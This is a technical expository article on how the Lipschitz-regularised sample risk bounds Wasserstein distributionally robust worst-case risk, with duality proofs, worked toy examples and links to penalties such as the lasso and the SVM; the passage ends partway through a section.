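# Lipschitz regularisation as a substitute for worst-case risk: how the bound works and when it is tight enough to train with

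## Worst-case risk and why it is hard to minimise directly

Lipschitz regularisation trains a predictive model so that its errors stay small when the data in use differ somewhat from the training sample. It adds to the model's average error on the sample a penalty for how steeply that error can change as the data change. This sum is a substitute for the worst-case risk, which is the model's expected error under the worst data distribution near the sample. Minimising the worst-case risk itself is called distributionally robust optimisation, and for most modern models it takes too much computation to evaluate that risk inside a training loop.

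A data point $z$ usually consists of features $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and a label $y$ that the model should predict. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ is a number that measures how badly the model does on $z$. Most of the theory holds $\theta$ fixed and treats the loss as a function of the data point alone. With $n$ training points $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the sample average is

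$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

Another common name for it is empirical risk. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ that makes it small.

A low average loss on the training sample does not guarantee a low loss on new data, even from the same source. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute this to what decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. For a model fixed in advance, the sample average is neither too high nor too low in expectation. Training, however, picks the model with the lowest sample average, which favours models whose sample average happens to fall below their true expected loss. Suppose two models both have a true expected loss of 1, and the sample average of each comes out independently at 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance. The lower of the two is 0.9 three times in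 four, so the chosen model's sample average is 0.95 in expectation, while its true loss is still 1. In real applications the data source often changes too, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera loses contrast. With or without such a change, the training sample differs from the distribution that matters, and guarding against the difference requires a way to measure it.

### The Wasserstein ball

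Picture two distributions as two piles of earth with the same total mass. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. A transport plan, or coupling, states how much mass goes from each place to each other place. Formally it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(z, z')$ in which $z$ on its own follows the first distribution and $z'$ on its own follows the second. Write $\hat P_n$ for the distribution that puts mass $1/n$ on each training point, $Q$ for any other distribution, and $\Pi(Q, \hat P_n)$ for the set of all couplings of the two. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

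$$W_p(Q, \hat P_n) = \Big( \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(Q, \hat P_n)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z') \sim \pi}\, \|z - z'\|^p \Big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum picks out the cheapest plan and the norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the distance between data points.

Consider a sample with half its mass at 0 and half at 10, and a second distribution with half at 1 and half at 13. The optimal transport plan moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 13, over distances of 1 and 3. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is their mean, 2. At order 2 it is $\sqrt{(1+9)/2} \approx 2.24$, because squaring gives long moves more weight. As the order $p$ grows, the distance approaches 3, the length of the longest move. The distance of order $\infty$ depends only on that length.

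The distance is attractive here mainly because it respects geometry. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, measured the distance from the grey-scale histogram of a washed-out photograph to those of the original and of a version too dark to read. On a scale of 256 grey levels, the original was 30.7 away and the dark version 84.0, which matches what a viewer would judge. Work on classification often puts an infinite cost on changes of label, so that only the features can move, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) do for their supervised problems in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

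The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ is the set of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le r$. The radius is the amount of movement the modeller wants to guard against, and choosing it well is a separate problem. Even a small ball contains many kinds of distribution, including continuous ones, and allows a small amount of mass to move far. At order 1 with $r = 0.1$, one per cent of the mass can move a distance of 10 if the rest stays in place. The ball therefore covers rare events that are missing from the sample. Since $W_p$ never falls as $p$ rises, a higher order with the same radius gives a smaller ball.

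The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same points, so a ball built on it around the training data contains only reweightings of the training points. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out that such a ball never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. Because no distribution in the ball puts probability on new points, a bound based on how the loss changes between points does not apply.

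The worst-case risk of a model is the highest expected loss over the Wasserstein ball:

$$R_r(\theta) = \sup_{Q:\, W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\, \ell(\theta; z).$$

The supremum is the smallest upper bound on the expected loss over all distributions in the ball. For example, suppose the data are single numbers, with one training point at 0. The loss is zero except between 3 and 5, where it rises linearly to 1 at 4 and then falls linearly back to zero. The average loss on the sample is 0. Let the ball have order 1 and radius 1. Moving all the mass by 1 leaves the expected loss at 0, because the loss is flat there. Moving a quarter of the mass to 4 uses the same budget ($\tfrac14 \times 4 = 1$) and raises the expected loss to 0.25. No distribution in the ball does better, because moving mass from 0 never adds more than a quarter of a unit of loss per unit of distance, so the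 worst-case risk is 0.25.

The worst-case risk can also be infinite. Moving a share $m$ of the mass over a distance $r/m$ shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of exactly $r$ at order 1. If the loss is the squared error of a linear model, this raises the expected loss by an amount roughly proportional to $m (r/m)^2 = r^2/m$, which grows without limit as $m$ shrinks. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) therefore study squared error only at orders of 2 and above in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*.

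### Training against the worst case

Robust training minimises the worst-case risk in place of the sample average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q:\, W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\, \ell(\theta; z).$$

Minimising worst-case risk is like a game in which the modeller chooses $\theta$ and an opponent then chooses the distribution in the ball that gives the highest expected loss. If the ball contains the distribution the model encounters in use, the model's expected loss on that distribution is at most its worst-case risk.

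The difficulty lies in the opponent's problem, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call nature's subproblem in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. It is an optimisation over the infinitely many variables needed to describe a probability distribution. Even checking whether a candidate distribution belongs to the ball can be intractable. Kuhn and colleagues report in their 2019 tutorial that computing the Wasserstein distance between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on two points is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. However, the opponent rarely needs complicated distributions. Gao and Kleywegt show that where a worst-case distribution exists, there is one on at most $n+1$ points: each training point moves to a single new place, except for one whose mass may split between two. The toy case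 has this form, with three quarters of the mass left at 0 and one quarter on the hill.

What remains is to find where the points should go. A duality theorem, which Gao and Kleywegt prove under very general conditions, rewrites the worst-case risk as

$$R_r(\theta) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda r^p + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{z} \big[ \ell(\theta; z) - \lambda \|z - z_i\|^p \big] \Big\}.$$

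The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of transport. In the toy case the right value is a quarter, at which staying at 0 and moving to the top of the hill are equally good. The search over distributions is now a search over data points for each member of the sample, plus a search for $\lambda$. This makes the problem tractable for some losses. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain a convex problem of finite size whenever the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data.

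Neural networks do not generally fit that description. The expression in square brackets can have many peaks as $z$ varies, and an algorithm that climbs one may miss a higher one. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. No known method efficiently solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

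Training makes the worst case harder to find because each update to $\theta$ changes how the loss depends on the data. The data distribution that was worst for the old $\theta$ may be far from the worst for the new one, so the search has to start again at each of the many thousands of updates in a training run. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, still faced this problem after replacing the worst-case risk with an approximation for small radii. Their attack on the training images depends on an average slope of the loss over the whole training set, which in principle needs recalculating after every update. They instead estimated it at each batch from a random tenth of the training data and smoothed the estimates over time.

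Sinha and colleagues instead fixed the penalty $\lambda$ in advance. If the loss is smooth in the data and the penalty is large enough, each inner search has a single peak, and ordinary gradient ascent finds it. Training with this method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. However, the modeller no longer controls the radius. A fixed penalty may be right for some radius, but Bai and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to be even close to right for the radius the modeller intended.

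More recent work has not removed the problem. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists poor scaling and heavy worst-case computation among the weaknesses of the usual discrete methods. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) calls the worst-case risk intractable in general. The convex cases are exceptions, but most models that people now train are not convex.

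### Slopes in the data

A cheaper approach replaces the opponent's search with a single number that limits how fast the loss can grow. The Lipschitz constant of the loss is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\theta) = \sup_{z \ne z'} \frac{|\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta; z')|}{\|z - z'\|},$$

the slope of the steepest straight line joining any two points on the graph of the loss. In the toy case it is 1, the slope of the hillside, although the slope at the training point itself is 0. The sample average plus $r$ times this constant is an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

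In this definition, the data point moves and the parameters stay fixed. Much of optimisation theory uses a different Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the loss changes as $\theta$ moves and helps to set the step size of a training algorithm. Take the loss $|\theta x - y|$ with a single feature $x$, a fixed label $y$ and $\theta = 3$. Moving $x$ by one unit changes the loss by at most 3, whatever the value of $x$, so 3 is the constant that matters when the data shift. At a data point with $x = 10$, moving $\theta$ by one unit can change the same loss by 10.

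With several features, the steepest slope also depends on how one measures the size of a move. Suppose the prediction is $\theta^\top x$ with $\theta = (3, 4)$. A move $v = (v_1, v_2)$ in the features changes the prediction by $3v_1 + 4v_2$, and the dual norm

$$\|\theta\|_* = \sup_{\|v\| \le 1} \theta^\top v$$

is the largest change that a move of size 1 can produce.

| Size of a move | Best move of size 1 | Dual norm of (3, 4) |
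|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Largest absolute change | (1, 1) | 7 |

When the size of a move is the sum of the changes to the two features, a move of size one changes the prediction most if it changes only the feature with the larger weight. When the size is the largest single change, both features can change by a full unit. For the loss $|\theta^\top x - y|$ with fixed labels, the Lipschitz constant is exactly the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$, so the same model can have a large or small constant depending on the norm chosen for the data.

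### Adversarial risk

A closely related quantity comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model fail. Adversarial risk is the average loss when each training point may move separately by at most $r$:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_r(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{\|u_i\| \le r} \ell(\theta; z_i + u_i).$$

Adversarial risk gives each point its own budget, and any budget that one point does not use cannot go to another. The Wasserstein ball of finite order has one budget for all the mass, so an opponent can leave some points alone and push others much further. In the toy case at $r = 1$, the adversarial risk is 0 because the training point cannot reach the hill, while the worst-case risk is 0.25. The attack that Bai and colleagues use takes advantage of this shared budget by leaving images that the network already misclassifies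 unchanged and using the budget on the others.

Linear regression with squared error makes the comparison exact. Stefansson and colleagues show that, for orders from 2 upwards and with the labels held fixed, the worst-case risk equals

$$\sup_{t_1, \dots, t_n \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( |x_i^\top \theta - y_i| + t_i \|\theta\|_* \big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i^p \le r^p,$$

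where $t_i$ is the distance that point $i$ moves. Setting every $t_i$ equal to $r$ gives the adversarial risk. Suppose there are two training points with prediction errors of 0 and 2, and let $\|\theta\|_* = 1$ and $r = 1$. Separate budgets raise the errors to 1 and 3, for an adversarial risk of $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$. At order 2 the opponent does better to spend everything on the second point, which then moves by $\sqrt 2$. The errors become 0 and about 3.41, and the worst-case risk is about 5.83.

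At order $\infty$, only the longest move counts, so moving one point less does not allow another to move further. Chu shows that the worst-case risk then matches the adversarial risk up to an arbitrarily small increase in the radius. Lower orders give larger balls for the same $r$, so the worst-case risk at any order is at least as high as the adversarial risk. An upper bound on the worst-case risk is therefore also an upper bound on the adversarial risk.

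## How the bound is built from the sample average and the Lipschitz constant

For every model $\theta$ and every radius $r$, the bound states that

$$R_r(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the Lipschitz surrogate. Two short arguments prove the inequality. One traces each unit of mass back to the training point it came from. The other penalises the opponent for moving mass, and it also explains why the surrogate can exceed the worst-case risk.

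### Tracing mass back to its origin

Begin with order 1 and take any distribution $Q$ in the Wasserstein ball. A cheapest transport plan $\pi$ pairs each unit of mass at its new place $z$ with its origin $z'$, which is one of the training points. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\, \ell(\theta; z) - \hat R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta; z')\big] \le \mathrm{Lip}(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \|z - z'\| \le r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta).$$

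The equality holds because pairing the points changes neither average, as $z$ and $z'$ taken separately still follow $Q$ and the sample. The next step holds because the losses at two paired points a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$ times $d$. The average distance between paired points is the Wasserstein distance between $Q$ and the sample, which is at most $r$. The bound holds for every $Q$ in the ball, so it also holds for the supremum.

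Suppose the training points are 0, 1 and 2, the loss is $|z - 1|$ and the radius is 0.5. The losses are 1, 0 and 1, so the sample average is 2/3. Moving a point by $d$ changes its distance from 1 by at most $d$, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The surrogate is $2/3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 7/6$.

Shifting every point to the right by 0.5 uses the whole budget. The losses become 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their average rises only to 5/6, because the point that started at 0 moved closer to 1 and its loss fell. The bound doesn't account for such decreases. It treats every move as if it raised the loss at the steepest rate.

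The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the expected loss cannot fall by more than $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$. So if the true distribution lies within $r$ of the sample, the sample average is within $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$ of the true expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues extend this bound to the choice of model in their 2019 tutorial. If every model under consideration has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the lowest achievable sample average and the lowest achievable true expected loss differ by at most $rL$.

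The argument is half of a classical result, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, which describes the order-1 distance without mentioning transport:

$$W_1(Q, \hat P_n) = \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi) \le 1} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q\, \varphi(z) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n} \varphi(z) \big\}.$$

Here $\varphi$ ranges over all functions of the data whose steepest slope is at most 1. Two distributions are close in this distance exactly when all such functions have similar averages under both. The loss divided by its Lipschitz constant is one of these functions, and substituting it into the formula gives the bound. Kuhn and colleagues prove the bound this way in their 2024 survey.

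Tracing the mass shows that the two averages of a function with slope at most 1 can't differ by more than the transport distance. By the other half of the theorem, we can choose such a function to make the difference as close to that distance as we like. For instance, the earlier move of a sample from 0 and 10 to 1 and 13 covers an average distance of 2, and the average of $\varphi(z) = z$ also rises by 2, from 5 to 7. So multiplying the Lipschitz constant by anything smaller than $r$ would not give a valid bound for all losses. No better bound is possible from the sample average and the Lipschitz constant alone, although the worst-case risk of a particular loss may be much lower.

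### Putting a price on distance

Suppose the opponent must pay $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of distance that a unit of mass travels. For any $Q$ in the order-1 ball, the average distance is at most $r$, so the quantity $\lambda (r - \mathbb{E}_\pi \|z - z'\|)$ is never negative. Adding it to the expected loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\, \ell(\theta; z) \le \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta; z) - \lambda \|z - z'\|\big] \le \lambda r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z \big[\ell(\theta; z) - \lambda \|z - z_i\|\big].$$

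The expression in brackets is the loss at the destination minus the penalty for moving there. The last step moves each training point's mass to wherever this difference is largest. The final expression, which we call $D(\lambda)$, does not depend on $Q$, so it is an upper bound on the worst-case risk for every $\lambda \ge 0$. This is called weak duality.

Now set the price equal to the Lipschitz constant. By the definition of the constant, $\ell(\theta; z) \le \ell(\theta; z_i) + \mathrm{Lip}(\theta) \|z - z_i\|$ for every $z$. The net value of a move can then never exceed $\ell(\theta; z_i)$, which is the value of staying put. No move pays, and

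$$D(\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)) = r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta) + \hat R(\theta).$$

The surrogate is thus the bound given by one particular value of $\lambda$. A larger value also leaves all the mass in place but increases the term $\lambda r$, so it loosens the bound. A smaller value may tighten it.

The toy case from the previous section has one training point at 0 and a loss that is zero except on a hill, which starts at 3 and reaches a height of 1 at 4. With radius 1, different prices give these bounds:

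| Price per unit of distance | Best destination | Net value there | Bound on the worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hilltop | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | hilltop | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | hilltop or home | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | home | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 (the Lipschitz constant) | home | 0 | 1 |

Every row gives a valid bound, and the lowest, 0.25, equals the worst-case risk. The surrogate exceeds it by 0.75 because it uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the slope of the hillside, while moving mass from the training point raises the loss by at most 0.25 per unit of distance. Replacing the Lipschitz constant with the steepest slope from a training point would tighten the bound, but would again require searching over destinations for each training point.

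Sometimes the best penalty per unit of distance is low enough that the opponent still gains by moving mass. If the radius in the toy case is 8, the opponent can move all the mass to the hilltop with half the budget. A larger budget wouldn't raise the loss any further, so the best penalty is 0. This gives a bound of 1, the height of the hill, while the surrogate is 8.

### Why the best price leaves no gap

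By strong duality, the theorem from the previous section, the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk. To see why, let $v(u)$ be the worst-case risk when the budget is $u$. A larger budget never hurts the opponent, so $v$ never falls. It is also concave (it bends downwards or stays straight), because if one distribution uses a budget of $u_1$ and another uses $u_2$, an equal mixture of the two needs at most the average of the budgets, and its expected loss is the average of theirs.

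A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents. Among the straight lines of slope $\lambda$ that lie on or above $v$, the lowest crosses the vertical axis at the highest value of $v(u) - \lambda u$, which is the best total the opponent can achieve once the transport penalty is subtracted. That total is the average of the net values in $D(\lambda)$, because the opponent can choose the best destination for each training point separately. The line's height at $u = r$ is therefore $D(\lambda)$, and minimising over $\lambda$ finds the line that touches the curve at $r$. In the toy case, the curve rises with slope 1/4 until $u = 4$ and is flat after that, while the surrogate starts at the same point and rises with slope 1 throughout.

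Kuhn and colleagues prove the theorem in their survey for a positive radius and a loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps. They credit the proof to *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022), which covers any transport cost, any measurable loss and any reference distribution. Its one condition is that choosing the best destination point by point and then averaging gives the same result as choosing the best plan as a whole. This is easy to check for a finite sample, but a continuous reference distribution needs technical conditions. The Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on the theorem, because weak duality is enough to prove it.

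Strong duality settles the example with the points 0, 1 and 2. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1, moving mass further away increases the penalised loss without limit, so $D(\lambda)$ is infinite. The best multiplier is $\lambda = 1$, and the worst-case risk equals the surrogate, 7/6.

### One bound for every order

The surrogate, derived so far for the order-1 ball, also bounds the worst case over any ball of higher order with the same radius. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a $p$-th power is at least the $p$-th power of the average, so the higher-order ball lies inside the order-1 ball and its worst case can be no larger. The order-$\infty$ ball also lies inside the order-1 ball, because if no mass moves further than $r$, the average move is at most $r$.

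The penalty argument also works at higher orders $p$, but with a different $\lambda$. At order 2, the penalty for a move of length $t$ is $\lambda t^2$, which is so small for short moves that, wherever the loss has a nonzero slope, some of them increase the loss by more than the penalty, however large $\lambda$ is. The net gain from a move is at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)\, t - \lambda t^p$. With $\lambda = \mathrm{Lip}(\theta) / (p\, r^{p-1})$, this expression is largest at $t = r$, where it equals $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)(1 - 1/p)$. The budget term $\lambda r^p$ adds $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)/p$, so the two sum to $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$, and adding the sample average gives the surrogate again.

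The surrogate is the same at every order, while the worst-case risk falls or stays level as the order rises, so the slack never shrinks. In the toy case with radius 1, the surrogate is 1 at every order. The worst-case risk is 1/4 at order 1. At order 2, each unit of mass moved to the hilltop counts 16 against the radius constraint instead of 4, so only a sixteenth of the mass can move there, and the worst-case risk is 1/16. At order $\infty$ it is 0.

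### The constant of a loss built on a model

A loss usually has two parts. The model turns the features $x$ into a score $s = f_\theta(x)$, and an outer loss $h(s, y)$ compares the score with the label. Suppose the labels cannot move. If the outer loss changes by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ per unit of score, and the score by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f_\theta)$ per unit of movement in the features, then

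$$|h(f_\theta(x), y) - h(f_\theta(x'), y)| \le \mathrm{Lip}(h)\, |f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x')| \le \mathrm{Lip}(h)\, \mathrm{Lip}(f_\theta)\, \|x - x'\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a loss composed with a model is at most the product of their individual constants. Common losses with a constant of 1 include the hinge and logistic losses, where the label is $1$ or $-1$ and the sign of the model's score gives the predicted class.

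| Outer loss | Formula | Slope in the score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $\lvert s - y \rvert$ | $-1$ or $1$ | 1 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\, 1 - ys)$ | $0$ or $-y$ | 1 |
| Logistic | $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$ | $-y/(1 + e^{ys})$ | 1 |

The slope of the logistic loss is always below 1 in absolute value, but it approaches 1 as the score moves further to the wrong side of the decision boundary.

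For a linear model, $f_\theta(x) = \theta^\top x$, the constant of the score is the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$. All three losses then give the surrogate

$$\hat R(\theta) + r \|\theta\|_*.$$

With $\theta = (3, 4)$, Euclidean distances and $r = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5. If the size of a move is instead the largest change in any one feature, the penalty is $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.7. The lasso, a standard method for fitting linear models with few non-zero weights, uses this same penalty.

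Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a rule for the Lipschitz constant of any loss that is the maximum of finitely many linear pieces on unrestricted data. The constant is the largest dual norm among the gradients of the pieces. The rule also applies when labels can move. For example, the absolute loss $|\theta^\top x - y|$ has two pieces, whose gradients in $(x, y)$ are $(\theta, -1)$ and $(-\theta, 1)$. For $\theta = (3, 4)$ and Euclidean distances, allowing the label to move raises the constant from 5 to $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$.

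The product can overstate the true constant when the two parts are never steepest at the same place. If a model's scores always lie between $-1$ and $1$, the slope of the logistic loss is at most 0.73 in size, so a product that uses 1 for the loss is at least 1.37 times the true constant. Applying the rule layer by layer also bounds the constant of a neural network, but that bound is often much looser.

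Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant is a convex function of the loss, meaning that the steepest slope of a mixture of two losses is at most the same mixture of their steepest slopes. This gives the surrogate a practical advantage, because minimising it is a convex problem whenever the available losses form a convex set. But the constant can be hard to compute even for a convex loss. In their example, the loss is a linear function of the data plus the Euclidean length of a transformed data vector, and finding its constant is NP-hard when distance is measured by the largest change in any single coordinate.

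The penalty changes which model training selects only if the constant varies from model to model. Suppose the model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every data point, with loss $|z - \theta|$. The constant is 1 for every $\theta$. On the points 0, 1 and 2, the sample average loss and the surrogate are both lowest at the median, 1, whatever the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the same in the newsvendor problem, where a seller must choose how much to stock before knowing the demand.

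### Squared loss

The loss $(z - c)^2$ has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded data, because its average slope between $z$ and $z'$ is $z + z' - 2c$, which grows without limit. The surrogate is therefore infinite for every positive radius.

At order 1 the worst-case risk is infinite too, as the previous section showed. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that this holds however small the radius, so the worst-case risk does not approach the sample average as the radius shrinks. The gain from moving a point grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds any penalty proportional to distance, so $D(\lambda)$ is infinite at every $\lambda$. This is still true at $r = 0$, where the worst-case risk equals the sample average, which is why strong duality requires a positive radius.

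Gao and Kleywegt prove a general version for order $p$. If, for every number $M$, the opponent can find moves that gain more than $M$ times their transport cost, then the worst-case risk exceeds the sample average by more than $M r^p$ for every $M$, so it is infinite.

The worst-case risk can be finite even when the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Suppose the only training point is at 0 and the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 3$. The jump makes the constant infinite, so the surrogate is infinite too and useless as a bound. But at order 1 the opponent can move only a share $r/3$ of the mass as far as the jump, so the worst-case risk is only $r/3$ for radii $r$ up to 3.

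Squared loss has the same problem at order 2, where its worst-case risk is finite but the surrogate is still infinite. If the prediction errors of a linear model cannot exceed some number $B$, the slope of the squared error in the score is at most $2B$, and $2B\|\theta\|_*$ bounds the constant. Without such a limit, the bound has to use more information about the loss. A theorem in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues does this for smooth losses, and at order 2 it reads

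$$R_r(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + r \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla \ell(\theta; z_i)\|_*^2 \Big)^{1/2} + \frac{r^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Lip}(\nabla \ell),$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss in the data and $\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla \ell)$ is the fastest rate at which that gradient changes. The proof again traces mass back to its origin. It bounds the change along each move by the slope at the training point plus a term for the curvature of the loss, then averages over the plan. For the loss $(z - 1)^2$ on the points 0, 1 and 2 with $r = 0.5$, the three terms are 0.67, 0.82 and 0.25. Their sum, about 1.73, is exactly the worst-case risk at order 2.

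## When the bound equals the worst case

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that the Lipschitz surrogate equals the worst-case risk at order 1 if the loss is convex with a finite Lipschitz constant and the data can take any value. This result gives several standard penalties for linear models an exact meaning in terms of worst-case risk. At higher orders, the equality holds for far fewer losses.

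### Convex losses at order 1

We already have the upper bound, so we now need distributions in the Wasserstein ball whose expected loss comes as close to the surrogate as we like. We can build them by moving a small share $q$ of the total mass from one training point a distance $r/q$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The average distance moved is $q \times r/q = r$ for any $q$, so the new distribution lies in the ball.

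To see how much this raises the expected loss, write $L$ for the Lipschitz constant and $\ell(z)$ for the loss of the fixed model. For any small $\delta > 0$, there are two points $a$ and $b$ such that the loss rises from $a$ to $b$ by at least $L - \delta$ per unit of distance. Let $v$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $a$ towards $b$. The average slope of a convex function from a fixed starting point never falls as the distance grows, so the loss keeps up this rate beyond $b$:

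$$\ell(a + tv) \ge \ell(a) + (L - \delta)\,t \quad \text{for all } t \ge \|b - a\|.$$

The mass starts at a training point $z_1$ and not at $a$. Starting there changes the loss at each end of the path by at most $L\|z_1 - a\|$. Setting $t = r/q$ and multiplying by the share that moves, we find that the expected loss rises by

$$q\Big[\ell\big(z_1 + \tfrac{r}{q} v\big) - \ell(z_1)\Big] \ge (L - \delta)\,r - 2qL\|z_1 - a\|.$$

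The last term vanishes as $q$ shrinks, and $\delta$ can be as small as we like. The worst-case risk is therefore at least the surrogate, $\hat R(\theta) + r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$.

In the example with training points 0, 1 and 2, loss $|z - 1|$ and radius 0.5, the share of mass moved does not have to shrink. Moving the whole point 2 to 3.5 shifts a third of the mass by 1.5, an average distance of 0.5. The losses become 1, 0 and 2.5, and their mean is 7/6, the value of the surrogate. The opponent can reach the same mean by moving 0 to $-0.75$ and 2 to 2.75, or by moving every point by 0.5 away from 1 (the middle point can go either way). These moves all work because the loss rises with slope 1 from each training point in at least one direction.

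The duality argument that the previous section applied to this example gives the same result for every convex loss, with $L$ in place of 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also start from the dual but describe the constant differently. A convex loss is the maximum of all the affine functions that lie on or below it, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm among their gradients. This description extends their rule for losses with finitely many linear pieces to every convex loss.

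### Linear models with a norm penalty

For a linear model with fixed labels, the surrogate is $\hat R(\theta) + r\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,\|\theta\|_*$, where $h$ is the outer loss that compares the score with the label. The product $\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,\|\theta\|_*$ is exactly the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the features, because unrestricted features can produce any score, including those at which $h$ is steepest. The absolute, hinge and logistic losses are convex, so for them the surrogate equals the worst-case risk.

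Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, worked out what this means for the standard methods. For logistic regression and for support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, minimising the worst-case risk is the same problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \hat R(\theta) + r\|\theta\|_*.$$

The radius is the weight of the penalty, and the distance measure between data points determines which norm the penalty uses. If movement in a direction counts as a small distance, that direction carries a high penalty, because a model that relies on it is easier to disturb.

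The same formula covers three common regression losses, with a different constant for each:

| Regression method | Outer loss for an error $e$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | zero up to a tolerance, then slope 1 | $r\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ |
| Huber regression | $e^2/2$ up to a threshold $c$, then slope $c$ | $r\,c\,\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ |
| Quantile regression | slope $\tau$ on one side of zero, $1-\tau$ on the other | $r\max(\tau, 1-\tau)\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ |

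The usual support vector machine penalises the square of the Euclidean norm, $c\|\theta\|_2^2$, which is not the penalty of any worst-case risk of this kind. But Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for every radius some weight $c$ gives the same fitted model, and vice versa. Equating the gradients of the two penalties gives the matching weight, $r / (2\|\theta\|_2)$, evaluated at the fitted $\theta$. Training with the squared penalty therefore also protects against a ball of distributions, but the user can compute the ball's radius only after training.

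Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trace the links between robustness and regularisation to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who studied least squares with uncertain data in the 1990s, and to Xu and colleagues, who derived the lasso and the support vector machine from a worst case over shifts of the training points. The Wasserstein version protects against every distribution in the ball, not only the shifted copies of the sample that those earlier results covered.

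The robust interpretation also needs fewer assumptions than the usual Bayesian explanation of these penalties, which treats the weights as draws from a normal or a Laplace distribution. Kuhn and colleagues suggest in their survey that it helps to explain why regularisation works so well in practice. But with fixed labels, every distribution in the ball has the same mix of labels as the training sample, which amounts to assuming that the labels were recorded without error. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this hard to defend in most applications and prefer a finite cost for changing a label.

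### Which losses qualify at each order

Convexity is more than the order-1 proof needs. The proof uses only the fact that the loss still rises at close to its steepest rate far from the data. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, this condition is

$$\sup_{\|v\| = 1}\ \limsup_{t \to \infty}\ \frac{\ell(z_0 + tv) - \ell(z_0)}{t} = L.$$

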